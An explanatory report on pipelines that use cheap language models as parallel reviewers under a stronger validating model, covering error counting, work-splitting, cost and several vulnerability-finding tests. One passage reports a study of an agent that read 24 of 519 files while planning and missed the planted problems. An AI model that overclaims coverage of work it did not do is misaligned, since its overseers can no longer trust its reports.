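# Cheap language models as parallel reviewers checked by a stronger model: cost, error rates and reliability

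## What a review pipeline is and how its errors are counted

A review pipeline is a program that uses many language models to look for errors in material and a stronger model to check their reports before anyone acts on them. The material is mostly source code. Companies run pipelines on each proposed change to a program, and security teams run them on whole codebases to look for vulnerabilities. Researchers have also started to run them on scientific papers.

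A *reviewer* is one session of a language model, usually a small and cheap model, with a narrow task such as looking for one class of bug in one file. The *orchestrator*, which is the stronger model and the program around it, assigns the tasks, checks the results and writes them up. A *finding* is a reviewer's specific claim that something is wrong at a stated place, and a *false finding* describes no real error. *Validation* is the step that tests a finding and keeps or rejects it. A model's *harness* is the prompts, tools and program code around it.

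### The path of one finding

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a good example of a review pipeline, which the internet infrastructure company uses to search its own code for security holes. Three agents (model sessions that can use tools) first read the repository and describe its architecture and the ways someone might attack it. The program that runs the pipeline then splits the work by area of code and class of attack, and many reviewers run at once. For example, one reviewer might be given a loop that parses incoming messages and reads from the wrong part of memory. It compiles the thirty or so lines of the loop, runs them with memory protection switched on and observes the bad read. Before it can file a finding, it has to state who the attacker would be and what boundary the attack crosses, and attach a proposed patch and a test that triggers the fault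 in the original code.

Ordinary code then confirms, without using a model, that the files named in the finding exist and that the test and patch parse. A separate agent, which can't file its own findings, tries to disprove this one. If the finding survives, the program merges it with any others that share its root cause. A second system, using a different model, then works out whether an attacker could reach the fault in production. That system can draft the fix, but a person has to review it before it enters the codebase.

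By June 2026 Cloudflare's reviewers had produced 20,799 raw findings, of which about 12,057 survived validation. Findings from another harness brought the pool to 13,841. Of these, 5,442 were duplicates and 1,154 belonged to the wrong repository or posed little risk, which left 7,245 for engineering teams. These counts measure how much the later stages remove, but not how many of the rejected findings were real or how many of the 7,245 were false.

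Other pipelines keep roughly this order. Anthropic's commercial product, described in *Code Review*, gives each parallel agent a different class of issue, checks the candidates against how the code behaves, removes duplicates, ranks the rest and posts them as comments. It never blocks a change, and approval is "still a human call", according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alibaba tool that starts one reviewer per changed file, then runs a filter that can delete comments but not add them. MDASH, the vulnerability finder described in Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), ends by constructing and running an input to trigger the bug, where the type of bug allows it.

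### Why people split the work

The obvious alternative to a review pipeline is to give everything to one strong model in one long session. A pipeline can cover a lot of material for less money, because small models cost a fraction of what strong ones do, and it can do so quickly, because narrow tasks can run in parallel. Long sessions also have a problem that spending more doesn't fix.

The amount of text a model can take in at once is called its context window. Cloudflare first ran its whole audit in one session, but after about an hour the window filled up and bugs from earlier in the session dropped out. The company now keeps every agent below 25% of its window. Models seem to get worse well before the window is full. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four flagship models on long searches, and the models gave up or offered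 unsure wrong answers with plenty of room left. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (March 2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that every one was less accurate at the greater length. DeepSeek V3.1 lost 5 percentage points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 28. Many of those models are old by now, so the size of the drops probably matters less than the fact that every model got worse.

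Paina, Müller and colleagues, some of whom work at the software company LogicStar.ai, ran the most direct test of bug finding itself in *PROBE* (2026). In October 2026 they had GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, audit 20 code repositories in one session each. It reported 65 bugs and found 0.9% of the bugs that the maintainers later fixed. When they split the same repositories into 740 small sets of files with a session for each, the figure rose to 5.8%, and to 7.6% when each session also got background on the project and the surrounding code. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 0.6% to 7.9%. A session that reports about three bugs for an entire repository has probably stopped early, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation for the low single-session figures.

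How cheap the reviewers are depends on what you compare them with. Many production systems use mid-priced models. For example, the merge-request reviewer in Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) puts Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex under a coordinator running Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4. Cloudflare's vulnerability pipeline instead searches with whichever frontier model is best at the time. Microsoft uses distilled models (small ones trained to imitate larger ones) to debate findings in bulk, so its cheap models do part of the checking.

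### Recall, precision and the base rate

Suppose a codebase has 1,000 functions and 10 of them are faulty. One reviewer checks every function once, which is called a *pass*. It catches half of the faulty functions and wrongly flags 3% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty functions | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Clean functions | about 30 | about 960 | 990 |

*Recall* is the share of the real errors that the reviewer finds, which is 5 out of 10, or 50%. *Precision* is the share of its findings that are real errors. Although the reviewer is right about 97% of the 990 clean functions, it wrongly flags the other 3%, or about 30. Only 5 of its roughly 35 findings are real errors, so its precision is about 14%.

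The reason is the *base rate*, the share of the functions that are faulty to begin with, which is 1% in this example. If *r* is recall, *f* the share of clean functions flagged and *b* the base rate, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If half the functions were faulty, the same reviewer would report 250 real errors and 15 false ones, a precision of 94%. Precision measured on a test set therefore applies to real code only if the two have similar base rates, and they often don't. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) points out that vulnerable code is usually much rarer than sound code. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) reports that even in BigVul, a well-known dataset for training and testing vulnerability detectors, only 6% of the samples are vulnerable. At that rate, the reviewer in the example would have a precision of about 52%.

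The effect is just as strong for a much better reviewer. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models in November 2026 on 114 pairs of chip-design modules, each containing one buggy module and one correct one. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, missed 3.5% of the buggy modules and rejected 1.8% of the correct ones. On that evenly balanced set, 98% of the modules it rejected were buggy. With the same error rates, that share would fall to about 35% if only 1% of the modules were buggy.

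A precision of 14% is a decent start for an orchestrator, though it might well be useless if the findings went straight to engineers. The orchestrator has 35 functions to check instead of 1,000, and one in seven of them is faulty instead of one in a hundred. But validation can only remove findings, so it can't recover the five faults that the reviewer missed.

Recall tends to fall as precision rises, because a system that reports more is usually wrong more often. Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 in two harnesses on 200 real code changes for which experts had verified 1,505 review comments. The model matched 28.9% of those comments at 7.2% precision in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 20.0% at 33.9% precision in Alibaba's tool. Papers often combine recall and precision into their harmonic mean, F1, which doesn't show whether a system misses too many problems or raises too many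 false ones.

### Measuring recall when nobody knows all the errors

Measuring precision is laborious but simple, because someone can check each finding. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an automated checker to examine published AI papers. Researchers reviewed all 316 findings from 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Recall also depends on the number of errors nobody has noticed, which checking the findings can't reveal. Cloudflare gives no recall figure for its vulnerability pipeline because it considers any such figure "entirely speculative". Instead, it tracks whether repeat runs keep finding new bugs, which they do.

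One way around this is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. The checker in *To Err Is Human* found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. Microsoft used an unpublished device driver from its job interviews that contains 21 deliberate vulnerabilities. In May 2026, MDASH found all 21 with no false findings. For larger test sets, people automate the planting. In *FLAWS* (2025), language models made 713 test cases by inserting errors into peer-reviewed papers, with each error meant to invalidate a key claim.

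Measured recall depends on how hard the planted errors are to find, which is up to whoever plants them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. Their first attempt was so easy that the models' scores reached the ceiling, and they made the errors harder only by deleting text as well as altering it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) grades its planted errors from subtle to blatant, and almost every system detected more of the blatant ones on average. The strongest systems, including GPT-5.5 with a structured prompt, still caught 57–73% of the subtle ones.

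Planted errors also seem to be easier to catch than real ones. Mahmud compared them on the same 42 chip designs, where the 12 models together missed 9 of 504 planted bugs and 28 of 504 real ones (mostly bugs that code-writing models had made themselves), so recall fell from about 98% to 94%. A likely reason is that a planted bug often changes one visible symbol, whereas code containing a model's own mistake looks right throughout. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), one of whom works at the review-tool maker VibeOps, report a far larger gap in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored an F1 of 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real fixes. Much of that gap probably comes from other differences between the two tests. The real changes had a median of 117 lines against 5 for the planted ones, and the answer key counted the lines each fix altered as bug locations, so some plain tidying-up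 may have counted as missed bugs.

Errors planted by a model may be the sort that models notice, which would inflate recall. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) raises this concern about its own test, and a manual audit there judged only 82.5% of a sample of planted errors to be valid. Planting errors is also a poor way to count false findings. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text and counted any finding that matched none of them as false, even if it described a real defect that was already there.

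The other method is rediscovery, in which researchers take material whose errors have since been found, go back to the version before the fixes, and count how many of those errors the reviewers find. Paina and colleagues took the 20 repositories as they stood on 1 January 2025 and searched the next 18 months of changes for bug fixes. After excluding bugs introduced later, they had 2,457 that were present at the start. A finding counts as a match if fixing its root cause would also fix the known bug. Microsoft ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components and reports a recall of 96% on 28 known vulnerabilities in one and 100% on 7 in the other. The company warns that these are small retrospective counts and don't predict the rate for future bugs. It had also written a plugin specifically for proving bugs in the first component, so the 96% may not apply to code without one.

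The main advantage of these errors is that they are real, but a model may have seen the fixes in training. According to *BenchChecker* (2026), between 62% and 79% of the fixes in six well-known bug benchmarks are in The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models. Paina and colleagues tested for this by checking whether models did better on bugs that were fixed earlier, and found no evidence that they did. They couldn't rule out memorization for three models with no published training cut-off, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

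A list of known errors also includes only those that people have found and labelled. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) calls its measure a "known-defect detection rate" because a code change may contain other, unlabelled defects. Incomplete lists can make precision look much lower than it is. In *PROBE*, no model's precision exceeded 8.1% when measured against the maintainers' fixes, yet a panel of models that tried to demonstrate each bug judged 84% of the unmatched findings to be real, and the researchers' own blind grading mostly agreed with the panel. Recall is easier to interpret, provided it is read as a share of the known errors. The best run, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort, recovered 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers fixed within 18 months, but the share it found of all the bugs in those repositories is unknown.

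## How the work is divided among narrow reviewers

A pipeline can divide a review by kind of error, with one reviewer looking for security holes and another for slow code. It can instead divide the material, giving each reviewer a file or a section, or give several reviewers the same task and pool their findings. Most real systems combine these methods, and the choice affects which errors all the reviewers miss.

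### By kind of error

The best evidence for specialist reviewers comes from peer review. AAAI, a large AI conference, had a pipeline review all 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe its five stages, which look for errors in a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. They planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference and compared the stages with a single general-review prompt, using a frontier model. The general prompt caught 43% of the errors, while the stage meant for each kind of error caught 61%. Each stage was better at catching its own kind of error than the other four.

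The gain was largest for errors in the story, where detection rose from 35% to 67%. For correctness, it rose only from 61% to 69%, which could be chance. The stages ran in sequence and each had access to the earlier results, which may have helped the later ones. But the story stage came first and gained the most, so narrow focus probably accounts for much of the improvement.

Security review shows a similar effect. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) uses separate prompts for different security issues. Replacing them with a single question about whether the code had any security issue lowered F1 from 64% to 47%. Reviewers can also take different steps of the same argument. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Project Glasswing* (2026), a summary of a May 2026 Cloudflare post, reports that the model reasoned better when one agent judged whether code was buggy and another judged whether an attacker could reach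 the bug.

Adding specialists doesn't always help. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) tested every combination of four agents, for correctness, security, performance and style, on 99 code samples. The correctness agent scored 76% alone and 79% when paired with the performance agent, but all four together scored 72%. The average score rose from 33% for one agent to 72% for all four mostly because larger teams are more likely to include the correctness agent, which is in three-quarters of three-agent teams but is only one of the four single agents. The other agents added noise on general bugs, which is presumably why the full team did worse than the correctness agent alone.

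The main weakness of this split is that no reviewer looks for errors outside the assigned categories. Cloudflare's vulnerability search starts with about ten built-in attack classes, and the agents that first read a repository can add new ones for that codebase, each with its own method.

### By part of the material

Splitting the material by part makes a session responsible for each file. Otherwise an agent may leave most of the material unread. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro that had to plan a software team's work from a project of 519 files. It opened 24 of them and missed all three planted problems, two of which were in records it never opened.

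Google's Paper Assistant Tool divides papers by theme. One agent groups the pages into segments, such as theory or experiments, and gives the denser segments more computation. Segments can overlap and can include pages that aren't next to each other. Each reviewer concentrates on one segment but receives the whole paper, so it can look up definitions in other sections. A final agent combines the reports and searches the web to catch references to papers or theorems that don't exist.

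*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the tool on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in equations and proofs. The tool found 26 of the errors, while a single call to the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16. The researchers work at Google and built the tool they tested. The tool uses much more computation than a single call, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work.

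Splitting a paper this way can also catch fewer errors than not splitting it. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* includes a system called 'coarse, which gives each section of a paper its own agent, in parallel. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it found 21% of planted errors, while a single prompt covering the whole paper found 31%. The researchers think this is probably because 'coarse reports only its 5–10 highest-ranked comments. But in another of their tests, the single prompt produced only about 3.7 comments per paper with the same model, so the short list may not fully explain the gap.

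Fixed assignments also limit the search to places that someone thought to assign. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares two ways of searching open-source software with Claude Mythos Preview. Independent agents, each assigned a section of the core code, found 21 vulnerabilities using 6.5 million tokens. A group of 45 agents that shared a forum and chose where to look found 266 using 27 million tokens. About half of those were outside the core directories. Within the core directories, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per vulnerability. The two searches had only 12 vulnerabilities in common, so the independent agents found nine that the larger group missed.

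### By repeating the same task

Repeating the same review requires no plan for dividing the work, and because models vary from run to run, later passes find errors that the first one missed. Cloudflare found that a single run of its original security audit caught only about half the bugs that several runs did, and the bugs it caught tended to be the simpler ones. But Jayaram and colleagues point out that independent passes may all focus on the same sections and neglect others.

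False findings also accumulate over repeated passes. In their example, each pass reports ten issues and has a 10% chance of including a critical error. After ten passes, someone has about 100 issues to check and can expect one critical error among them.

Cloudflare's vulnerability search combines all three methods. It divides each repository into a grid of code areas and attack classes, and an agent keeps adding tasks for cells with thin coverage until the new tasks stop producing findings. If a reviewer notices something suspicious outside its own cell, it starts another session to investigate and continues its own task. These sessions make up about 9% of all tasks, ranging from almost none to a fifth depending on the model.

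### Faults that lie between reviewers

Suppose one file starts storing a delay in milliseconds while another still reads it as seconds. Each file may look fine by itself, so a reviewer who sees only one of them has little chance of catching the fault.

Such problems are fairly common in code review. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, sorted 350 proposed changes by where the evidence for the human reviewers' comments was located. For 43 of them (12%), it was in other files that depend on the changed ones, and for another 75 (21%), it was in unchanged code in the same file. These figures are rough, because the paper's description of the categories gives higher shares, 26% and 40%. The agents in *CR-Bench* (2026) were good at finding interface and integration defects but missed defects that depended on upstream code or the runtime environment.

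Showing each reviewer more of the surrounding code doesn't always help. It modestly raised GPT-5.6 Luna's recall in *PROBE*, but in Kumar's test all eight models found fewer issues as the prompt included more context. Kumar blames diluted attention in long contexts, but the prompts were only 2,000, 2,200 and 2,500 tokens long, so the content of the extra material probably mattered more than its length. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) runs the model both with and without extra context, merges the two lists of issues and prunes the result.

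Cloudflare's vulnerability search has a separate step for faults that cross repositories. A tracing agent follows the dependencies from vulnerable code to the repositories that use it, then starts new search tasks there. This requires an index of the functions in every repository and an accurate map of which code depends on which. Cloudflare advises smaller teams to leave this step out until they have more than one repository that matters.

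### Cloudflare's merge-request reviewer

Cloudflare first tried reviewing merge requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase, by putting the whole change into one prompt and asking a model to find bugs. The model reported syntax errors that didn't exist and suggested adding error handling to functions that already had it. In April 2026, Cloudflare described the system that replaced this prompt.

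First, ordinary code removes files that aren't worth reviewing, such as lock files (automatic lists of exact package versions), copies of other people's libraries, compressed web files and most machine-generated code. It keeps database migrations, even when a tool has labelled them as generated, because they can change how the database stores its data.

The program then assigns each change a risk tier based on its size and the files it touches. Any change related to authentication or cryptography gets a full review, however small it is.

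| Tier | Change | Agents, including the coordinator | Runs in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines in up to 20 files | 2 | 24,529 |
| Lite | Up to 100 lines in up to 20 files | 4 | 27,558 |
| Full | Anything larger, or any security-sensitive file | 7 or more | 78,611 |

The orchestrator's coordinator model starts the reviewers in parallel. In a full review, they cover code quality, security, performance, documentation, release management and compliance with Cloudflare's engineering rules. Another reviewer checks whether the project's instructions for AI coding agents are still up to date. Each reviewer has its own session and can search the codebase. Most have five minutes to finish, but the code-quality reviewer has ten because it reads more files.

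Cloudflare assigns models by job difficulty. The coordinator uses the strongest model, except in the trivial tier, where a Sonnet model is enough. The mid-priced models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, handle code quality, security and performance. Kimi K2.5, a cheaper open-weight model, handles the text-heavy work on documentation, releases and agent instructions.

Each reviewer's prompt lists what to flag and what to leave alone. The security reviewer should flag:

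- injection attacks, such as database commands hidden in user input
- ways around login or permission checks in the changed code
- passwords or keys written into the code
- insecure cryptography
- missing checks where untrusted data enters the system

It should not flag:

- theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions
- extra layers of defence where the main one is adequate
- problems in unchanged code that the merge request doesn't affect
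- suggestions to use a different library

Cloudflare thinks most of the value of prompt-writing comes from the second list, because developers soon learn to ignore a reviewer that keeps raising speculative problems. That seems plausible, but the company hasn't published a comparison of reviews with and without the list.

Reviewers return findings in a fixed format, each with one of three severities. "Critical" means the fault would cause an outage or an attacker could exploit it, "warning" means a measurable regression or a concrete risk, and "suggestion" means an optional improvement. The coordinator merges duplicates, moves findings to the right category and drops those it classifies as speculative, trivial or false. It reads the source code to check uncertain findings.

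It then posts one comment and a decision. A single warning in an otherwise clean change doesn't prevent approval, but any critical finding blocks the merge. An engineer can override the block by commenting "break glass", which happened on 0.6% of merge requests.

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 runs on 48,095 merge requests, at an average cost of $1.19 per run. It produced 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per run. This rate is low by design, but it doesn't measure how many findings were correct. The total may count some findings more than once, because each new push to a merge request triggers another review, and the coordinator has to repeat any finding the developer hasn't fixed.

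Cloudflare's code-quality reviewer produced nearly half of all findings. By the company's counts, 8.6% of that reviewer's findings were critical (6,460 of 74,898), although Cloudflare says its security reviewer had the highest share, at 4%. More than half of the findings that Cloudflare breaks down by reviewer were only suggestions.

### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic's product also splits the work by kind of error, but the company doesn't publish a fixed list of specialists. Anthropic says large or complex changes get more agents and a deeper read, while trivial ones get a light pass. In Anthropic's own use, the product reported findings on 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 per change. It reported findings on 31% of changes under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. Larger changes contain more bugs, so these figures don't measure what the additional agents contribute.

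A review costs $15–25 and takes about 20 minutes on average, compared with a median of under four minutes for Cloudflare's system. Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* describes a related service that uses more reviewers and by default refuses changes of more than 500 files or 8,000 lines.

The two companies also treat old bugs differently. Cloudflare tells its security reviewer to ignore bugs in unchanged code unless the merge request affects them. Anthropic's system reports existing bugs under a separate label. While reviewing a change to encryption code in the storage-software project TrueNAS, it found an old bug nearby that was erasing stored encryption keys on every sync. Cloudflare's rule keeps comments relevant to the developer's change, but it could leave a bug like that one unreported.

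Customers can adjust the review with a REVIEW.md file, which the system inserts into every agent's prompt. The file can exclude generated code, cap the number of minor comments or require findings about behaviour to cite a specific line. Anthropic warns that a long file weakens the rules that matter most.

Anthropic also offers a plugin that divides the work among five parallel reviewers, partly by what each one reads. One looks for bugs and another checks the change against the project's written instructions. The other three draw on the change history, comments on earlier changes and comments in the code. A reviewer that reads the change history may notice, for example, that a change brings back a problem someone fixed a year ago.

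### Keeping each session's context small

Dividing the work saves little context if every reviewer still receives everything. In Cloudflare's merge-request system, the program saves the changes to each file separately, and reviewers open only the ones they need. The merge request's description and earlier comments go into one shared file. Copying them into seven prompts would use seven times as many tokens. The coordinator still has to take in every reviewer's results, so the program warns when the coordinator's prompt exceeds half of the estimated context window.

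The vulnerability search's 25% limit is stricter, but it seems to be a rule of thumb, since Cloudflare reports no comparison with other limits. Besides giving agents narrow tasks, Cloudflare saves each finding to a database as soon as it appears, so no session has to hold the findings of earlier ones.

Papers are harder to divide, because a proof on page 30 may rely on a definition on page 4. *PaperDoctor* (2026) converts a paper and its code once into a shared store of text sections, page images, code files and references. Each check then requests only the pieces it needs.

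OpenAIReview, an open-source system tested in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, instead keeps a running summary of the paper's definitions, equations, assumptions and claims. It reads one passage at a time, together with the neighbouring passages and the summary so far. After each passage, a separate call to the model adds anything new to the summary. The system can therefore detect that a symbol's meaning has changed since an earlier section without having the whole paper in the prompt.

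In a June 2026 test on 24 papers with planted errors, OpenAIReview raised recall from 31% to 56% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 60% to 72% with GPT-5.5, compared with one prompt for the whole paper. With GPT-5.5, detection of false claims rose from 67% to 83%, while detection of small changes to formulas rose only from 46% to 47%. This is roughly the pattern to expect from giving the model a summary of earlier passages, since a reader can often catch a wrong sign within a single equation. But the researchers think such a harness helps mainly because the model writes more comments, so the summary may explain only part of the gain. The summary also slows the review, because each passage has to wait for the summary of the one before it.

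### Merging duplicates

Every way of splitting the work produces duplicate reports. A security reviewer and a code-quality reviewer may report the same missing check, reviewers of different files may report symptoms of the same fault, and repeated passes will find some of the same problems.

For one merge request, the coordinator can read all the findings together. This doesn't work for a large collection, because *N* findings form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, and comparing each pair would need a call to a model. A hundred findings make 4,950 pairs, and the 13,841 in Cloudflare's system make about 96 million.

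Matching file names or wording takes little compute, but it doesn't reliably show whether two reports have the same cause. Cloudflare therefore uses ordinary code to narrow the search and a model to make the decision. The code builds an inverted index, which lists all the findings that mention a given file, function, security boundary or unusual word. The model then compares a new finding only with those that share some of these features. If each finding had ten such candidates, 13,841 findings would need at most about 138,000 comparisons.

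An agent then reads the short list and judges whether one fix would resolve several findings. Each finding keeps a stable identifier across runs, so a bug that reappears reopens its old record. This stage removed 39% of the pool.

The index can miss duplicates that have no listed feature in common, which wastes an engineer's time. Wrongly merging two different faults is worse, because one of them may then go unfixed. Findings can also be lost when an orchestrator condenses many reports into one. Biswas and colleagues found that the stage of the AAAI pipeline that assessed a paper's significance caught 53% of the planted significance errors, but only 45% appeared in the final review.

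## How well one cheap reviewer does on a narrow task

Every pipeline depends on how well a single reviewer can answer a narrow question about a small piece of material. The best-known test of this came after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners, had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort checked whether much cheaper models could spot some of the same bugs. Fort is chief scientist at AISLE, which sells a system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

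### Spotting a bug in isolated code

The first was a 17-year-old bug in the network file-sharing code of FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. One function copies login data from an incoming message into a 128-byte buffer that already holds 32 bytes. Nothing checks that the data fits in the remaining 96 bytes, so an attacker can send more, overwrite the memory beyond the buffer and take over the machine.

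Fort gave eight models this function, told them that the length of the data came from the network, and asked for a security assessment. Each model got one prompt and no tools, and all eight found the overflow. The smallest was GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model that uses 3.6 billion of its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. DeepSeek R1 was much larger, with 671 billion parameters, but all eight were far cheaper than Mythos.

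A 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a related operating system, was much harder. To explain it, a model has to identify a missing lower limit on one number, a comparison that gives the wrong answer when two numbers are about two billion apart, and the resulting write through a null pointer. Although the prompt hinted at the faulty comparison, only GPT-OSS-120b explained all three, and Kimi K2 got part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD bug as critical, called the OpenBSD code robust.

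The third task was a short Java program that looks open to an injection attack but isn't. It puts the user's input in a list between two fixed words, deletes the first item and reads the second. After the deletion, the second item is a fixed word, so the input never reaches the database. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 followed this correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 called the code vulnerable.

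Across these results, from more than 25 models, size was a poor guide to which models would pass. Fort describes the results as close to "inverse scaling", meaning that smaller models did better. That seems too strong, because Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-120b also failed, while OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed. The task is also a single snippet from a public benchmark. The original run dates from May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 now gets it right.

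### Recognising the repaired version

Two days after publishing, Fort added another test because a reader had found that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability in the FreeBSD function after the fix. Six models assessed the vulnerable and fixed versions three times each.

| Model | Found the bug in the faulty version | Reported a bug in the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
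| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Critics of the test added up the last column and got 12 false alarms in 18 trials. Three of the six models answered "vulnerable" every time, so their answers didn't depend on which version they had. In the most common false alarm, models said that a negative length could get past the new check. The length can't be negative because the code stores it as an unsigned number.

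If a reviewer found every bug but wrongly flagged clean functions at that rate, and 1% of functions were faulty, only about 1.5% of the functions it flagged would actually be faulty. The false alarm rate should be lower on most clean code, because ordinary code looks much less like faulty code than a freshly repaired function does. Still, the eight-out-of-eight result is much less impressive given the same models' false alarms on the repaired function.

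### Who chooses the code

The other objection is that Fort chose the function in advance. FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 files, and knowing which few dozen lines to look at is arguably most of the work. Fort accepts that the results are an upper bound on how well the models would do in an autonomous scan, but argues that a program could pick out the suspicious code or give a cheap model every file.

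A week later, Fort's *System Over Model* described a scanner that does the latter. A cheap model, GPT-5.4 Nano by default, writes security notes on a file, uses them to look for bugs, and then rechecks each finding over several rounds. Six models scanned the whole 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD bug and found the bug in 13 of 18 runs. On the repaired file, 17 of 18 runs did not report that bug. These results are much better than those of the earlier test, probably in large part because of the rechecking. The 17 runs may still have reported false findings about other parts of the file.

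The scanner then went through the entire FreeBSD kernel in 10 hours, and hundreds of its findings passed its own checks. Fort used coding assistants to review the scanner's 30–40 highest-confidence findings, and several were real bugs, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. All the scans and tests cost under $100 in model fees. Fort doesn't report how many of the hundreds of findings were false.

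A program can do the choosing, at least for some bugs, but someone then has to deal with the false findings. In June 2026, for *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, who sells a course on building such pipelines, ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with Gemma 4 31B. Of the 30 findings that survived, one was a real defect, and it wasn't the target. The model had dismissed the target after reporting a length check that isn't in the code.

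That miss was bad luck, because Gemma found the bug in all 17 further runs on the same file. The false findings were a more persistent problem. With GPT-OSS-20b, 21 findings remained, and the target bug was again not among them. Adding a stage to check whether an attacker could reach each fault cut Gemma's 30 findings to 5.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a less favourable test from April 2026. The company, which sells code-scanning tools, asked five models to find the vulnerability in a whole file and then in only the relevant function, with eight runs of each. The table counts the runs in which the model's main finding was in the right function.

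| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function alone | OpenBSD, whole file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | 3 or 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Semgrep's totals for DeepSeek differ by one from its list of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the right FreeBSD function in seven of the whole-file runs, but only after naming a different bug. When given only the OpenBSD function, the models identified all three parts of the bug in just four of the 40 runs, and in at least one of those DeepSeek then concluded that the code was safe.

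According to Semgrep, no model found either the OpenBSD or the FreeBSD bug without extremely revealing hints. That is fair for OpenBSD but understates the company's own FreeBSD results, because three frontier models found the fault every time when given the function, though none worked out the exact size of the overflow. The models that failed on whole files were mostly expensive, so narrowing the task seems to have mattered more here than the price of the model.

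The prompt matters too. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD bug in 2 of Semgrep's 8 whole-file runs and in all 3 runs with Fort's scanner. Semgrep simply asked the model to find the vulnerability, whereas Fort's scanner gives it notes on the file and worked examples of memory bugs. The scoring also differed, since Semgrep counted only the main finding.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested three models on six of the publicised bugs in May 2026, giving each model the right file and tools for reading it. GPT-5.5 found the target in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude Opus model in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. (The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists is for a May 2025 version of Opus 4.) Kimi K2 found none even though it submitted the most candidates and had caught the FreeBSD bug every time in Fort's single-function test. The models usually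 failed because they settled early on other suspicious code in the file. A narrower assignment makes this less likely because it includes less unrelated code.

### Why repaired code is the hard part

Stronger models also have trouble with repaired code. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested 68 models on pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair containing a vulnerable function and its fixed version. To get a pair right, a model had to flag the vulnerable version and clear the fixed one. In results from September 2026 on 1,000 pairs, Grok 4.3 was right on 25%, the small Qwen3-8B on 21%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 18% and GPT-5.2 on 11%.

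Tossing a coin for each function would get 25% of pairs right and another 25% backwards. Opus 4.8 got 2% backwards, against 11% for Qwen3-8B, so Opus was better at telling the versions apart than its score suggests. Subtracting the backwards pairs from the correct ones gives a fairer measure, on which 37 of the 68 models were indistinguishable from a program that flags a fixed share of functions without reading them.

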